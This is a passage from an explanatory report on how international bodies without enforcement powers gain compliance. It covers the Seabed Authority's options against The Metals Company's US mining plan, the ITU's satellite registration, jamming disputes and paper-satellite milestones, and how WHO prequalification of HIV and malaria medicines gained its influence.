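| Public naming | A contractor fails to deal with concerns about its performance | Three companies in 2025 |
| Fine | Any breach, in proportion to its seriousness | None |
| Suspension or termination of a contract | Serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or defiance of a final court ruling | None |
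| Emergency order to stop or change operations | Serious harm to the marine environment is likely | None |
| Suspension of a member state's rights | The Chamber finds gross and persistent violations by that state | None |

Except for emergency orders, the Authority cannot enforce a fine, suspension or termination until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to go to court, so a dispute could last for years. In July, Greenpeace and the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups, urged the Council to suspend or terminate a contract if necessary.

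None of these measures applies to the United States, which is not a member, or to The Metals Company USA, which has no contract. The Authority can punish only NORI and TOML, and only for their own part in the American plan. Terminating their contracts would deprive the parent company of its fallback, but the Authority would also lose its main legal leverage over the group. The threat of termination is strongest while the US permit remains uncertain, and would be much weaker once the company could mine without the Authority.

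The sponsoring states, Nauru and Tonga, must supervise their contractors and so could also act, but neither has shown any sign of doing so. Nauru sent its vice-president to the hearing to support NORI's request, and Tonga welcomed the Commission's recommendation when the Council discussed the extension.

### What else could deter exit

Under article 137 of the convention, parties must not recognise rights to seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. If The Metals Company shipped nodules to a smelter in Japan, for example, an opponent could ask a Japanese court to reject the company's title to them. But the convention does not specify what a party must do with a disputed shipment, and no court has had to decide, because nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially.

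American licences had wider recognition in the 1980s, when Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and others agreed with the United States to avoid licensing overlapping sites. All these partners later joined the convention. Alberts and Alegría know of no country other than the United States that now accepts applications to mine in international waters on its own authority.

The Metals Company also depends on partners outside the United States. Its main offshore contractor, Allseas, has its headquarters in Switzerland, which is a party to the convention. The company is looking for processing plants abroad and considering new ones in the United States. Using an American ship and plant would avoid many of these risks, but the company would have to pay for them before it had sold any metal.

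A mine whose legal title most countries may reject is a risky investment. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes mounting legal risks for companies that rely on US permission. Shareholders seem less worried. The company's shares rose 13 per cent in morning trading on 9 November, when it announced that the decision was expected in December.

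Opponents can also cause delay by suing in American courts. On 30 September two conservation groups sued NOAA over its certification of an exploration application from The Metals Company USA. The groups argue that the agency failed to publish the studies and other documents that the 1980 Act requires, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Even if they win, NOAA could publish the documents and repeat the procedure. The case does not challenge the United States' claim that it may license mining without the Authority.

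So far, these risks have not kept other companies away. Alberts and Alegría found that US applications and existing US rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone cover about half as much seabed as the international community has designated for mining. Companies filed most of those applications within the past year and a half, and some of the areas they want overlap with each other.

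## Why do states follow the ITU's rules on radio frequencies and orbits?

States mostly follow the ITU's rules because two stations that use the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals. The ITU cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter, but it has 194 member states and no rival. The United States licenses seabed mining outside the Seabed Authority, yet it files American satellite systems with the ITU. China, Russia and Iran also file theirs there.

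### From ships' radios to satellites

In the early 1900s Marconi's company dominated wireless at sea and told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that carried rival equipment. Governments met in Berlin in 1903 and again in 1906, when they adopted the first Radio Regulations and required stations to accept messages regardless of the sender's equipment. In 1927 a conference in Washington divided the usable frequencies among services such as broadcasting and shipping. Governments still chose frequencies for their own stations and reported them to a bureau in Bern, which only listed them.

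A list could not settle who had the better claim, so a 1947 conference in Atlantic City created the International Frequency Registration Board, with eleven members, to examine new entries for possible interference and keep a master register. Governments did not let the board forbid a transmission. A 1963 conference allocated frequencies to communications satellites and required governments to coordinate these satellites with stations on the ground. A 1971 conference extended the coordination requirement to satellites that might interfere with each other.

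A 1992 reform divided the old board's work between two bodies. The permanent staff of the Radiocommunication Bureau examine filings and maintain the Master Register. The twelve part-time members of the Radio Regulations Board approve the detailed rules for applying the treaty and consider appeals in disputes. On 16 November 2026, member states elected the board for 2027 to 2030, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Board members serve as individuals and must stay out of decisions that directly concern their own governments. Only governments can amend the Radio Regulations, which they do at World Radiocommunication Conferences held every three or four years. The next conference is in 2027.

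### How a satellite enters the Master Register

The ITU licenses nobody. Under the Radio Regulations, a private company needs a licence from the responsible government before it may transmit. That government also makes the ITU filing. A geostationary satellite, which keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and so stays above one point on the equator, goes through six steps:

1. **Advance notice.** The Bureau publishes a general description of the planned system. For a satellite that needs coordination, it now takes this from the coordination request.
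2. **Request for coordination.** The government submits the orbital position, frequencies, power and coverage. The date matters, because later filers have to coordinate with earlier ones.
3. **Technical examination.** The Bureau checks that the regulations allow this kind of service on these frequencies and that the power is within the limits. It then identifies the governments whose systems the new satellite might affect.
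4. **Talks.** Those governments, usually with their operators, negotiate changes to power, coverage or frequencies. The Bureau can help, but cannot impose a settlement.
5. **Notification.** The government submits the final details and lists the agreements it has reached. The Bureau examines the filing again.
6. **Entry.** The Bureau records the frequencies in the Master Register. The satellite must also go into service by a deadline, normally seven years after the filing.

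In many frequency bands, the third step picks out every geostationary system within a fixed arc, typically six to eight degrees on either side. A government with a satellite further away can ask to join the talks if the new signals would add too much noise to its receivers. Engineers express noise as a temperature, and the usual threshold is

ΔT / T > 6%

where T is the receiver's existing noise temperature and ΔT is the increase. For a receiver at 150 kelvins, the threshold is an increase of 9 kelvins.

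An entry with a favourable finding has a right to international recognition, which means other governments must take it into account when they assign frequencies, to avoid causing harmful interference. Interference is harmful if it endangers a safety service, or seriously degrades or repeatedly interrupts any other radio service. If talks with other governments fail, the filing government can still insist on an entry, but it must immediately stop any harmful interference to systems whose owners did not agree. A government that refuses to negotiate can therefore weaken a rival's entry but cannot block it.

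A government can also lose its chance to object by staying silent. Under several ITU procedures, the Bureau assumes that a government has no objection if it has not commented within four months. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the Board told the Bureau to treat Iran as having objected in every case that might affect Iran. By July the Bureau was again receiving comments from Iran, and the Board told the Bureau to end the arrangement if Iran no longer needed it, according to the ITU's *无线电规则委员会第102次会议决定摘要* (2026), a summary of that month's decisions.

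The ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026) show that in March the Bureau was taking 14 months to process coordination requests, against its limit of four. Staff shortages and filings for enormous constellations had caused a backlog. Board member Yvon Henri warned that long delays could lead governments and operators to disregard the regulations.

### Operating without protection

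A government may authorise a station that departs from the regulations if it causes no harmful interference to users who comply and claims no protection from their interference. In April 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission used this option for AST SpaceMobile, a company planning a large satellite constellation. The company may use five narrow channels in an amateur radio band to control its satellites in emergencies, but only outside the United States. According to ARRL's *FCC Approves Limited Emergency Use of 70 cm Band by AST SpaceMobile* (2026), each emergency use is limited to 24 hours, and the countries that host the ground stations must agree. The International Amateur Radio Union objected that the company should have used frequencies allocated to satellite control.

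Some entries in the Master Register give no protection either. Governments have not yet allocated frequencies above 275 gigahertz to any service. Under a rule the Board approved in July 2026, the Bureau gives every filing for these frequencies an unfavourable finding, but can still record it for information. Other users then know about the station but don't have to protect it.

Military radio has a broader exemption. Under Article 48 of the ITU constitution, member states retain "their entire freedom" over military radio installations. These installations must still follow the rules against harmful interference "so far as possible", and must generally comply fully when they provide public services. Armed forces often register their satellites anyway, because they also want protection from interference. Italy, for example, has filings for its SICRAL military satellites, and in July 2026 it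 asked the Board for more time to bring them into use. The exemption matters more when armed forces want to disrupt someone else's signals.

### Why honouring the register usually pays

Suppose operators A and B have neighbouring satellites and can each use one of two channels. A clear signal is worth 10 on channel 1 and 8 on channel 2, and the register gives channel 1 to A. If both choose the same channel, neither has a usable service. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

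| | B uses channel 2, as registered | B uses channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses channel 1, as registered** | 10, 8 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses channel 2** | 0, 0 | 8, 10 |

B would like to swap channels, but while A stays on channel 1, B gets 8 by following the register and 0 by breaking it. A would also lose by moving alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

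If the operators swapped channels, that would be an equilibrium too. Without a register, they could therefore collide while each waited for the other to move. B might also seize channel 1, hoping that A would give way. If B thinks A will give way with probability *p*, seizing channel 1 is worth 10*p* on average, and staying on channel 2 is worth 8(1 − *p*). Seizing channel 1 is the better choice only if *p* is above 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The register makes A less likely to give way, because A has the recognised claim. Other governments have a reason to support A, because they rely on their own entries.

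This works as long as both sides want a clear signal. The incentives change if B is a government that wants to silence A's broadcasts. Suppose that B values this at 12, more than a clear channel of its own:

| | B transmits on channel 2 | B transmits on channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses channel 1** | 10, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **A uses channel 2** | 0, 12 | 8, 10 |

B now gains 4 by moving to channel 1 and jamming A. If A escapes to channel 2, B gains by following, so whichever channels they use, one of them gains by moving. In practice B may lose even less by jamming, because it can aim a strong signal at the satellite from the ground while keeping all its own services. A penalty greater than 4 would keep B off A's registered channel, but the ITU has no such penalty. Its constitution provides for arbitration, which is compulsory only between states that have joined an optional protocol.

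### Jamming by Iran and Russia

After Iran's disputed presidential election in June 2009, jamming disrupted BBC Persian and other foreign channels on satellites of the French operator Eutelsat. France complained to the ITU, and in March 2010 the Board urged Iran to find the source of the interference and eliminate it with the highest priority. The jamming did not end for good, and the BBC put its Persian channel on additional satellites, much as A changes channels in the example.

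In 2012 governments strengthened the Radio Regulations. A government that learns of a breach by a station under its jurisdiction must now take the necessary action as well as establish the facts. Eutelsat nevertheless reported new jamming from Iran during the protests of autumn 2022. In July 2026 Iran complained to the Board about programmes on the Persian-language channel Iran International, and the Board replied that it had no mandate over content. Although the Board can protect a broadcaster's signal, it cannot settle the political dispute that gives a government a reason to jam it.

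In 2024 Ukraine, France, Sweden, the Netherlands and Luxembourg complained that Russia was interfering with European satellites. According to The Record's *UN urges Russia to ‘immediately’ cease interference in European satellites*, the interference affected channels that mainly carried Ukrainian programmes. The countries also complained of disruption to GPS and danger to air traffic control. Advanced Television's *EU satellites disrupted by Russia* (2024) named the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad as one source of the interference. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to "immediately cease any deliberate action" that caused harmful interference.

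An ITU agenda from March 2025 lists further complaints from Sweden and Luxembourg. A year later the results were mixed:

- France had reported no interference since March 2025.
- Luxembourg said that the interference had ended. It asked Russia to name a contact for future cases, but the Bureau had received no reply.
- Sweden and Russia had set up contact points, and Russia promptly acknowledged Sweden's reports. Interference with the Astra 4A satellite was still continuing on 20 March 2026.

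Interference with satellite navigation has also continued. The ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service* describes interference from a source on Russian territory affecting receivers in Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania. In July 2026 Lithuania reported continued jamming and false navigation signals, and interference with mobile networks near Kaliningrad. It said Russia had not answered its reports. The Board again urged Russia to prevent such transmissions and to reply.

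Russia uses the same complaints procedure. It told the Board that since January 2025 someone in Ukraine had been deliberately interfering with its Yamal 402 satellite, which carries television and civilian communications. The Board urged Ukraine to comply with the rules. A Bureau official had said in March that Ukraine was unlikely to reply, because the two countries were at war.

In another case, Britain reported interference with a BBC shortwave frequency, and China submitted measurements that showed only the BBC's own signal. British engineers checked the frequency daily from 26 March 2026, during the Board's spring meeting, and found no interference. In July the Board thanked both governments for cooperating. Nobody had admitted causing the interference, so it remains unclear how much the Board did to end it.

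### Starlink in Iran

The longest recent dispute is over Starlink, the satellite internet network of the American company SpaceX, which has no licence to operate in Iran. The dispute does not involve jamming by the accused side. *Russia, Iran accuse Elon Musk's Starlink of violating international law* (Tirone, 2026) reports that smugglers have brought in an estimated 50,000 terminals, which protesters used when the authorities blocked other communications. Norway is responsible for the network's compliance because it made the main ITU filings.

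The Board first considered Iran's complaint in March 2023. Iran then showed by measurement that a terminal on its territory could reach the internet through Starlink. Norway and the United States replied that SpaceX did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, and that checking the location of every terminal was impracticable. But users in Iran had received a warning in English and Persian, which suggested to the Board that the network already knew where they were. SpaceX disabled the terminals that Iran identified, and others continued to work. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic* traces the Board's decisions as its demands grew:

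| Board meeting | What it found or asked for |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | A ban in customer contracts is not enough; unauthorised terminals must be disabled |
| March 2025 | There is evidence of unauthorised transmissions, and Norway should have them stopped remotely if necessary |
| Late 2025 | SpaceX has disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals elsewhere, so it is able to do so |
| March 2026 | Norway has broken its obligations, but the Board cannot suspend Starlink's frequency assignments |
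| July 2026 | Neither Norway nor the United States has replied; the Board repeats its requests and its lack of power to suspend |

Norway and the United States dispute the Board's reading of the rules. The Board considers that a government must use any available means to stop unauthorised transmissions once another government has reported them, though it admits that the rules only imply this duty. Norway said it would not force its operator to act without an explicit requirement, and the United States accused the Board of exceeding its mandate. The Board plans to report the problem to the 2027 conference, where governments could write a clearer rule.

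Under the payoff model, Norway can hold out because Starlink's service in Iran does not interfere with signals in Norway or the United States, so neither government suffers for allowing it. The United States may even want it to continue. The Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, cites a Reuters investigation as reporting that the Biden administration asked SpaceX to activate Starlink in Iran during the 2022 protests.

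The Board can, however, remove an entry that nobody appears to use. At the same meeting in July 2026, it cancelled the entry for a Chinese satellite network, BLMIT-1, because China had not answered requests for proof that the network was still operating. But it cannot suspend an entry on the grounds that the responsible government has broken the rules on unauthorised terminals.

Iran has also acted outside the ITU. On 4 October 2026 it summoned the Norwegian ambassador to protest. An Iranian official claims in the Tehran Times article *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink* that the country's own equipment disrupted about 80 per cent of Starlink's data packets during unrest in December. No independent measurement supports that figure.

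### A penalty from outside the ITU

Italy's neighbours have complained for about two decades that Italian FM radio stations drown out their own. Croatia alone has submitted some 11,700 reports. The Board repeatedly urged Italy to act, with little effect. The European Commission then opened an infringement procedure, which can lead to heavy fines, and Italy gave the Commission a detailed plan to remove the interference. Board member Chantal Beaumier regretted that the plan had come only after its pressure.

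The threat of fines has not yet ended the interference. In July 2026 the Board found a serious lack of progress, and Italy had still not supplied the details of its plan that the Board requested in March. France reported that Italy had suspended their bilateral talks and had cited the Commission's procedure as the reason. The Board told Italy that the procedure did not replace its obligations under the ITU's treaties.

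## How does the ITU deal with claims to orbits that nobody uses?

A government that files early with the ITU has a stronger position than one that files later, even if it has no satellite. Systems that exist only in such filings are called paper satellites. Since 1997 governments have tried to discourage them with disclosure rules, fees and deadlines, but countries now file for far more satellites than anyone has launched.

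### Why companies file for more than they need

Roberts argues in *A Lost Connection* that filing costs far too little to deter companies from seeking an early place in the coordination queue. Some want to sell or lease the rights. Others plan a real network but file for extra positions and frequencies, to leave room for growth or because they expect to lose some claims to competitors. Their competitors file extra claims for the same reasons, which makes the queue longer.

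Much of the burden of unused claims falls on companies further back in the queue. A company with a satellite under construction may have to negotiate with a government whose satellite will never fly. If nobody tells the ITU that a project has failed, the project's filing can keep others from using the frequencies for years.

### Tonga's sixteen positions

Mats Nilson, an American, had been chief strategic planner at Intelsat, a satellite organisation owned by more than 120 governments. He had noticed that Intelsat was not claiming positions over the fast-growing Asia-Pacific region. His own company had once held American permission to use two positions, but the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) withdrew it in 1985 because the company lacked the money to build satellites. The ITU did not require applicants to show they had the money, and filing was free.

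Nilson persuaded the king of Tonga, a country of about 100,000 people with no satellites, to file for sixteen orbital positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Elbowing for a Piece of Space* (1993) dates the plan to 1988, and *Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) dates the registration to March 1990. Satellites using the same frequencies normally had to be two degrees apart, so there was room for 180 around the equator, and Tonga had claimed almost 9 per cent of those positions. A private company, Tongasat, was to lease out Tonga's positions for about $2 million a year each. The king's daughter owned 40 per cent of the company and Nilson owned 20 per cent.

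Five Intelsat member countries protested to the ITU's registration board that Tonga was stockpiling orbital positions for speculation. Intelsat argued that Tonga could not use so many itself and wanted to corner the market, and in August 1990 it petitioned the ITU to change the rules. Other critics warned that leasing positions would raise the cost of satellite services for newly developing countries, whereas rich countries had already obtained, for free, most of the positions they needed. The rules did not require a government to show that it needed the positions it claimed.

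In June 1991 Tonga and the board agreed that Tonga could keep six orbital positions until 1999 if it gave up the rest. Tonga soon added three more. Some in the industry praised the outcome as a victory for small countries that could not afford their own satellites. The protests had reduced Tonga's claim, but other countries could still make similar claims.

Some of the positions did come into use. Rimsat, a small company from Indiana, leased several and moved a used Russian satellite to one of them, at 134 degrees east, in 1993. An Indonesian satellite was already transmitting there on the same frequencies. Each side threatened to drown out the other's signals, and the ITU could not make either move. Van Fossen found that customers paid considerably less for satellite services through Tonga's positions than through the established operators, and he suspected this explained much of the hostility.

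### Contracts, fees and deadlines

In 1997 a world radio conference introduced a rule called administrative due diligence. Governments must name the manufacturer of a planned satellite and the company that will launch it, and give details of the contracts. This makes it harder to maintain a filing without a real project. But governments can submit the information late in the period allowed for bringing the satellite into use, so a paper satellite can hold its place for years before then. The rule also does not cover every frequency band.

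The ITU Council introduced cost-recovery fees in the same year. Falle, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *One million (paper) satellites*, credit the fees with eventually curbing some speculative filings for geostationary orbit. Member states rejected proposals for fees designed to deter excessive filing, so the charges reflect the ITU's processing costs. A company that expects to earn millions from an orbital position can easily afford them.

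Deadlines put more pressure on governments, but a single old satellite could meet one. The 1997 conference shortened the time limit for new filings from nine years to seven. Tonga still had positions under the older limit, and Tongasat bought an ageing American-built satellite, renamed it Esiafi-1 and moved it to 70 degrees east. *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (Via Satellite, 2003) reported that the satellite would carry telephone and data services, but that doubters could see it as a placeholder. Since 2012, a geostationary satellite has had to stay in position for 90 days to count towards the deadline.

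The loophole was much larger for constellations, which are groups of satellites that move across the sky in lower orbits. According to *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022), one satellite in one orbital plane is enough to bring a whole system into use, even if the filing covers thousands.

### How the milestones work

By 2019 governments agreed that constellations needed further deadlines but disagreed about the pace. SpaceNews reported that the United States wanted operators to deploy 10 per cent of their satellites in three years, 50 per cent in five and all of them in seven. France and Italy preferred 10 per cent in two years, 30 per cent in four and 90 per cent in seven. The conference adopted the first deadline from the French and Italian proposal and the other two from the American one. The ITU announced that operators must deploy 10 per cent within two years after the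 seven-year deadline, 50 per cent within five and 100 per cent within seven. The rule covers the main frequency bands for commercial satellite communications.

An operator that misses a milestone does not lose its whole filing. Its government must reduce the recorded size of the constellation to at most ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice that number at the second, and the number itself at the third. If *N*₀ is the original size and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the numbers in orbit at the three milestones, the recorded sizes are:

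*N*₁ = min(*N*₀, 10*D*₁)

*N*₂ = min(*N*₁, 2*D*₂)

*N*₃ = min(*N*₂, *D*₃)

Suppose that a company files for 1,000 satellites and falls behind at every stage:

| Years after filing | Satellites required | Satellites in orbit | Recorded size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (deadline to begin use) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 9 (first milestone) | 100 | 60 | 600 |
| 12 (second milestone) | 300, half of 600 | 200 | 400 |
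| 14 (third milestone) | 400 | 350 | 350 |

The company keeps its claim for the 350 satellites it has launched and loses it for the other 650. But it held the full claim for nine years, the last two with a single satellite. If it had launched 100 by year nine, it could have kept the claim to all 1,000 until year 12.

The ITU's list of systems under the rule, as of April 2025, shows that some barely passed the first milestone. STEAM-1, a Norwegian filing for Starlink, covered 4,408 satellites and had 442 recorded as deployed, one more than it needed. SpaceX had about ten times the recorded number of Starlink satellites in orbit when that milestone fell due in 2023, so the figures do not show how many satellites an operator has. A Canadian system, COMMSTELLATION, missed the milestone, with one of its 118 satellites recorded as deployed.

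### A million satellites on paper

Falle and colleagues counted the constellations in the ITU's "as received" database, which lists filings before the ITU has examined them. They included systems of ten or more satellites filed between January 2017 and December 2022, and tried to exclude repeated filings for the same satellites. They found more than 300 constellations with over a million satellites in total, more than 115 times the number then operating. China filed about 65 of the constellations and the United States about 45.

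Rwanda accounted for roughly a third of the satellites. In September 2021 it filed for Cinnamon-937, a constellation of 337,320 satellites that media reports linked to the French-registered company E-Space. By June 2023 E-Space had scaled the network back, and France had filed for a separate system of 116,640 satellites on the company's behalf. One company's change of plan can therefore change the number of satellites filed for worldwide by hundreds of thousands.

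The total is also uncertain because companies divide and duplicate their filings. SpaceX spread its second-generation Starlink system over about 22 filings. The ITU has found that some operators split their systems because a single filing would exceed the power limits that protect geostationary satellites. Companies also file through several countries. Norway, Germany and the United States have all filed for SpaceX. Falle and colleagues warn that companies could choose the governments that scrutinize them least, as shipowners do with flags of convenience. Space Intel Report wrote in October 2023 that SpaceX had filed a network of 29,988 satellites through Tonga.

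China filed for more than 200,000 satellites in the last week of December 2025, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported. Two systems, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 96,714 each. Hill reports in *No more room in space?* that the institute behind them was registered only on 30 December and had no website. If the milestones apply to CTC-1, China needs one satellite in orbit by the end of 2032, 9,671 by the end of 2034, and the full 96,714 only by the end of 2039.

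Satellites filed with the ITU still need a national licence, and then someone has to pay for, build and launch them. By June 2026 China had filed for 244,000 satellites but had only 1,300 to 1,900 in orbit, according to Advanced Television's *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU* (2026). That is at least 128 filed for each one in orbit. IEEE ComSoc's *China ITU filing to put ~200K satellites in low earth orbit* compares the December filings with the FCC's authorisation of 7,500 more Starlink satellites. The Starlink figure is much smaller, but it counts satellites a company is licensed to operate.

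Plans for data centres in orbit involve even more satellites. In 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC to authorise up to a million satellites that would run computers on solar power. By July applicants had proposed more than 1.7 million satellites of all kinds to the FCC, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Paper calls for satellite ceiling linked to brightness* (2026). These are applications for American licences, so adding them to the ITU totals would count some satellites twice.

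### Do milestones stop hoarding or favour fast launchers?

Falle and colleagues doubt that the milestones deter speculation, because governments filed for over 900,000 of the million satellites after the 2019 conference. This is good evidence that the rule did not stop large filings, but nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The milestones also work mainly by shrinking claims after they are filed, and a system filed in 2020 does not reach its first milestone until 2029.

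The opposite complaint is that the rule favours companies with easy access to rockets. SpaceX launches its own satellites, while most of its competitors have to buy space on other companies' rockets. Rivada Space Networks, a German company, planned a constellation under two filings by Liechtenstein and asked for an extra year. It said war had removed launch capacity from the market, and it wanted the same extension for every constellation under the milestone rule. SpaceWatch.Global reported that the ITU refused.

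In 2023, however, the Radio Regulations Board waived Rivada's 10 per cent milestone. According to ISS Tracker's *Open Cosmos seeks deadline extension for broadband constellation*, the Board first reviewed the company's funding and its manufacturing and launch contracts. A year later Liechtenstein withdrew Rivada's licences in a dispute over a performance bond, money a company forfeits if it does not deliver. The filings remained valid because they belonged to Liechtenstein's government, which gave the licences to another company, Open Cosmos, in early 2026.

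Open Cosmos launched two prototypes in January and had to have half the constellation in orbit by 10 June. It asked for another year and blamed the failure of an Indian rocket, according to de Selding's *Open Cosmos asks ITU to extend deadline for broadband constellation*. In July the Board wanted more evidence of what the company had done. If the two prototypes were its only satellites, the normal rule would have reduced the constellation from 576 satellites to four. But on 3 November Space Intel Report wrote that the Board had granted the extension and halved the constellation, which would leave 288 satellites.

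The Board can therefore protect a slow project that has real contracts. That helps operators without their own rockets, but it also preserved a filing with barely any satellites after nearly twelve years. The Board does not grant every extension. In July 2026 it refused one for Globalstar's French-licensed satellites, according to SatNews' *ITU Rejects Globalstar Extension Request for French-Licensed HIBLEO Fleet* (2026).

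The milestones limit how long a company can keep a claim it does not use, but they do little to stop it from making the claim. They also favour companies that can launch quickly, as any rule that requires satellites in orbit will to some extent. A large refundable deposit would make speculation more expensive from the first day, but it would favour cash-rich companies. Falle and colleagues suggest higher fees for large filings, limits on the size of constellations, and bonds that operators get back after removing their satellites from orbit. Roberts prefers auctions, which would make companies pay for the value of a position but could shut out poorer countries.

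The next world radio conference meets in Shanghai from 18 October to 12 November 2027, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. A standing agenda item lets governments change the procedures for filing, coordinating and registering satellites, so they could use it to tighten the milestones. They will also consider how to give countries fairer access to several high-frequency bands, and what to do about unauthorised satellite terminals. No separate item proposes a general limit on the size of constellations. Wright and Falle, in *One million paper satellites*, thought reforms such as limits or higher fees might have to wait until the 2031 conference.

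## How did WHO prequalification gain power without a treaty, and how does it catch false data?

No treaty requires a drug company to apply for WHO prequalification. The WHO's power comes from the largest international buyers, which won't normally purchase HIV or malaria medicines unless the WHO has listed them or a strict national regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has approved them.

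### From vaccines to HIV medicines

Prequalification began in 1987 as a service to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, which was buying vaccines for countries that often could not assess them. Medicines came later, partly because of a small South African study of combination tablets for tuberculosis. Simple tests showed that the tablets contained rifampicin, their most important ingredient, but more sophisticated tests showed that in six of ten samples the patient's intestines did not absorb it, which made it useless. *A quiet revolution in global public health* ('t Hoen, Hogerzeil and colleagues, 2014) reports that the WHO received the results in 1999 and that regulators saw them only in confidence. Hogerzeil ran the WHO's medicines department in 2004, so this is partly an insider's account.

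Brand-name antiretrovirals, the drugs that suppress HIV, cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year in 2000. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic combination of three drugs for $350 a year. Most international buyers doubted that Indian regulators could verify the quality of such medicines. The WHO set up prequalification for medicines in March 2001, and in 2002 it published its first list of 41 products for treating people with HIV.

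Some rich countries objected that the WHO was helping generic manufacturers win new markets. The dispute grew in December 2003, when the WHO listed a pill that combined three antiretrovirals. No brand-name company sold such a pill, because different companies had developed the three drugs. Industry groups wanted new clinical trials. In March 2004, regulators from 23 countries met in Botswana and supported the WHO's view that trials were unnecessary if doctors already used the same drugs together successfully. A manufacturer only had to show that the pill produced the same drug levels in the blood as the separate tablets. According to 't Hoen and colleagues, new trials would have delayed generic combinations by several years.

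### Why manufacturers apply

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, founded in 2002, pays for treatment in poorer countries, but only with medicines that the WHO has prequalified or a strict regulator has approved. 't Hoen and colleagues consider this policy the most important reason for the prequalification programme's survival and growth. The UN Population Fund adopted a similar policy, and the market for unlisted medicines shrank. UNICEF and Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poorer countries, rely on the WHO's vaccine list in the same way.

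The American AIDS programme PEPFAR, a large buyer of HIV medicines, did not accept the WHO's decisions. It initially insisted on brand-name products. In 2004 the FDA created its own review for generic HIV medicines, called tentative approval, and PEPFAR paid only for medicines with FDA approval. The WHO had listed its first generic three-in-one pill in 2003, but the FDA did not approve one until mid-2006, according to *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment*. PEPFAR's patients had to wait, and a manufacturer that wanted both American and Global Fund orders had to deal with the FDA. The United States later accepted WHO listings for its malaria programme.

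By the end of 2025 the WHO had listed more than 1,700 products, including vaccines, diagnostic tests, syringes and bed nets, according to the WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). Donors spend billions of dollars a year on prequalified products, and vaccines account for nearly half of that. Manufacturers in low- and middle-income countries make over 40 per cent of the listed medicines and half of the vaccines.

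### From invitation to listing

A company cannot submit any medicine it likes. For a generic HIV medicine, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The WHO publishes an invitation that names the medicines, strengths and forms it wants. They normally come from its list of essential medicines or a treatment guideline.
2. The manufacturer sends a dossier on the purity of the ingredients, the stability of the product in tropical climates, and its absorption by human volunteers.
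3. Assessors from rich and poor countries review the dossier and send questions.
4. Inspectors visit the factory and, if necessary, the contract laboratory that ran the human study. The WHO can accept a strict regulator's recent inspection of a site instead.
5. If everything meets the standards, the WHO lists the product and publishes a summary of its assessment.

Prequalification is mostly done by correspondence between WHO and the company. In 2014, for example, WHO assessors reviewed extra quality data for an HIV tablet in March, April and May, and asked for more information each time. An inspection team visited a manufacturer of one ingredient in April. The assessors accepted the company's last answers in May, and WHO added the tablet to its list of prequalified medicines on 13 June.

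At that time, the WHO could prequalify a product in three months if its dossier was complete, and the fastest generic took six weeks. Poor dossiers took much longer. The WHO had also begun to charge manufacturers fees, because donors were paying for almost all of the programme. 't Hoen and colleagues asked whether fees would jeopardise its independence, since the WHO would be judging companies that helped to pay its staff.

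After listing, the manufacturer must report changes to the product, which the WHO calls variations, and get approval in advance for important ones, such as a new source of the active ingredient. The WHO reviews each listed medicine again every five years, a process called requalification, and inspectors can return at any time.

A listing can also speed up approval in individual countries. Under the Collaborative Registration Procedure, the WHO shares its full assessment and inspection reports with a national regulator if the manufacturer agrees. The regulator aims to decide within 90 days and can still refuse. African regulators have often relied on WHO listings instead of their own assessments, according to *Registering New Drugs for Low-Income Countries*, so the WHO's judgement also affects sales that no donor pays for.

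### Prices, quality and supply

The price of the main three-drug HIV combinations fell from $484 per patient in 2002 to $88 in 2008, partly because prequalification let generic manufacturers compete for large orders. The WHO's treatment guidelines also concentrated demand on a few combinations, and donors placed bigger orders. *Global mechanisms to improve affordability of high-priced medicines* attributes a fall of more than 80 per cent between 2004 and 2008 to all three causes. A 2006 estimate that every dollar spent on prequalification saved $200 in purchases therefore probably includes some savings that had other causes.

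*Combating poor-quality anti-malarial medicines* reports that in a 2008 survey, 3 of 83 prequalified medicines (3.6 per cent) failed to meet standards, compared with 29 of 48 others (60.4 per cent). This evidence has a similar weakness, because companies that apply to the WHO may have had better factories to begin with, so the WHO's review may not explain the whole difference. The listing was still a very good guide for a buyer choosing between two products.

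Of the 8 million people receiving HIV treatment in 2012, 6.5 million took prequalified medicines. Smaller buyers have had more trouble. *A survey of nongovernmental organizations on their use of WHO's prequalification programme* (Nebot Giralt, Ronse and Ravinetto, 2020) drew on interviews with people from 15 small and medium-sized organisations that buy medicines for poorer countries. Many complained that prequalified products were irregularly available and sometimes expensive. Most wanted the WHO to cover more essential antibiotics, cancer treatments and medicines for high blood pressure. A manufacturer has little reason to seek a listing for a medicine that no large donor buys.

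### What aid cuts do to the WHO's leverage

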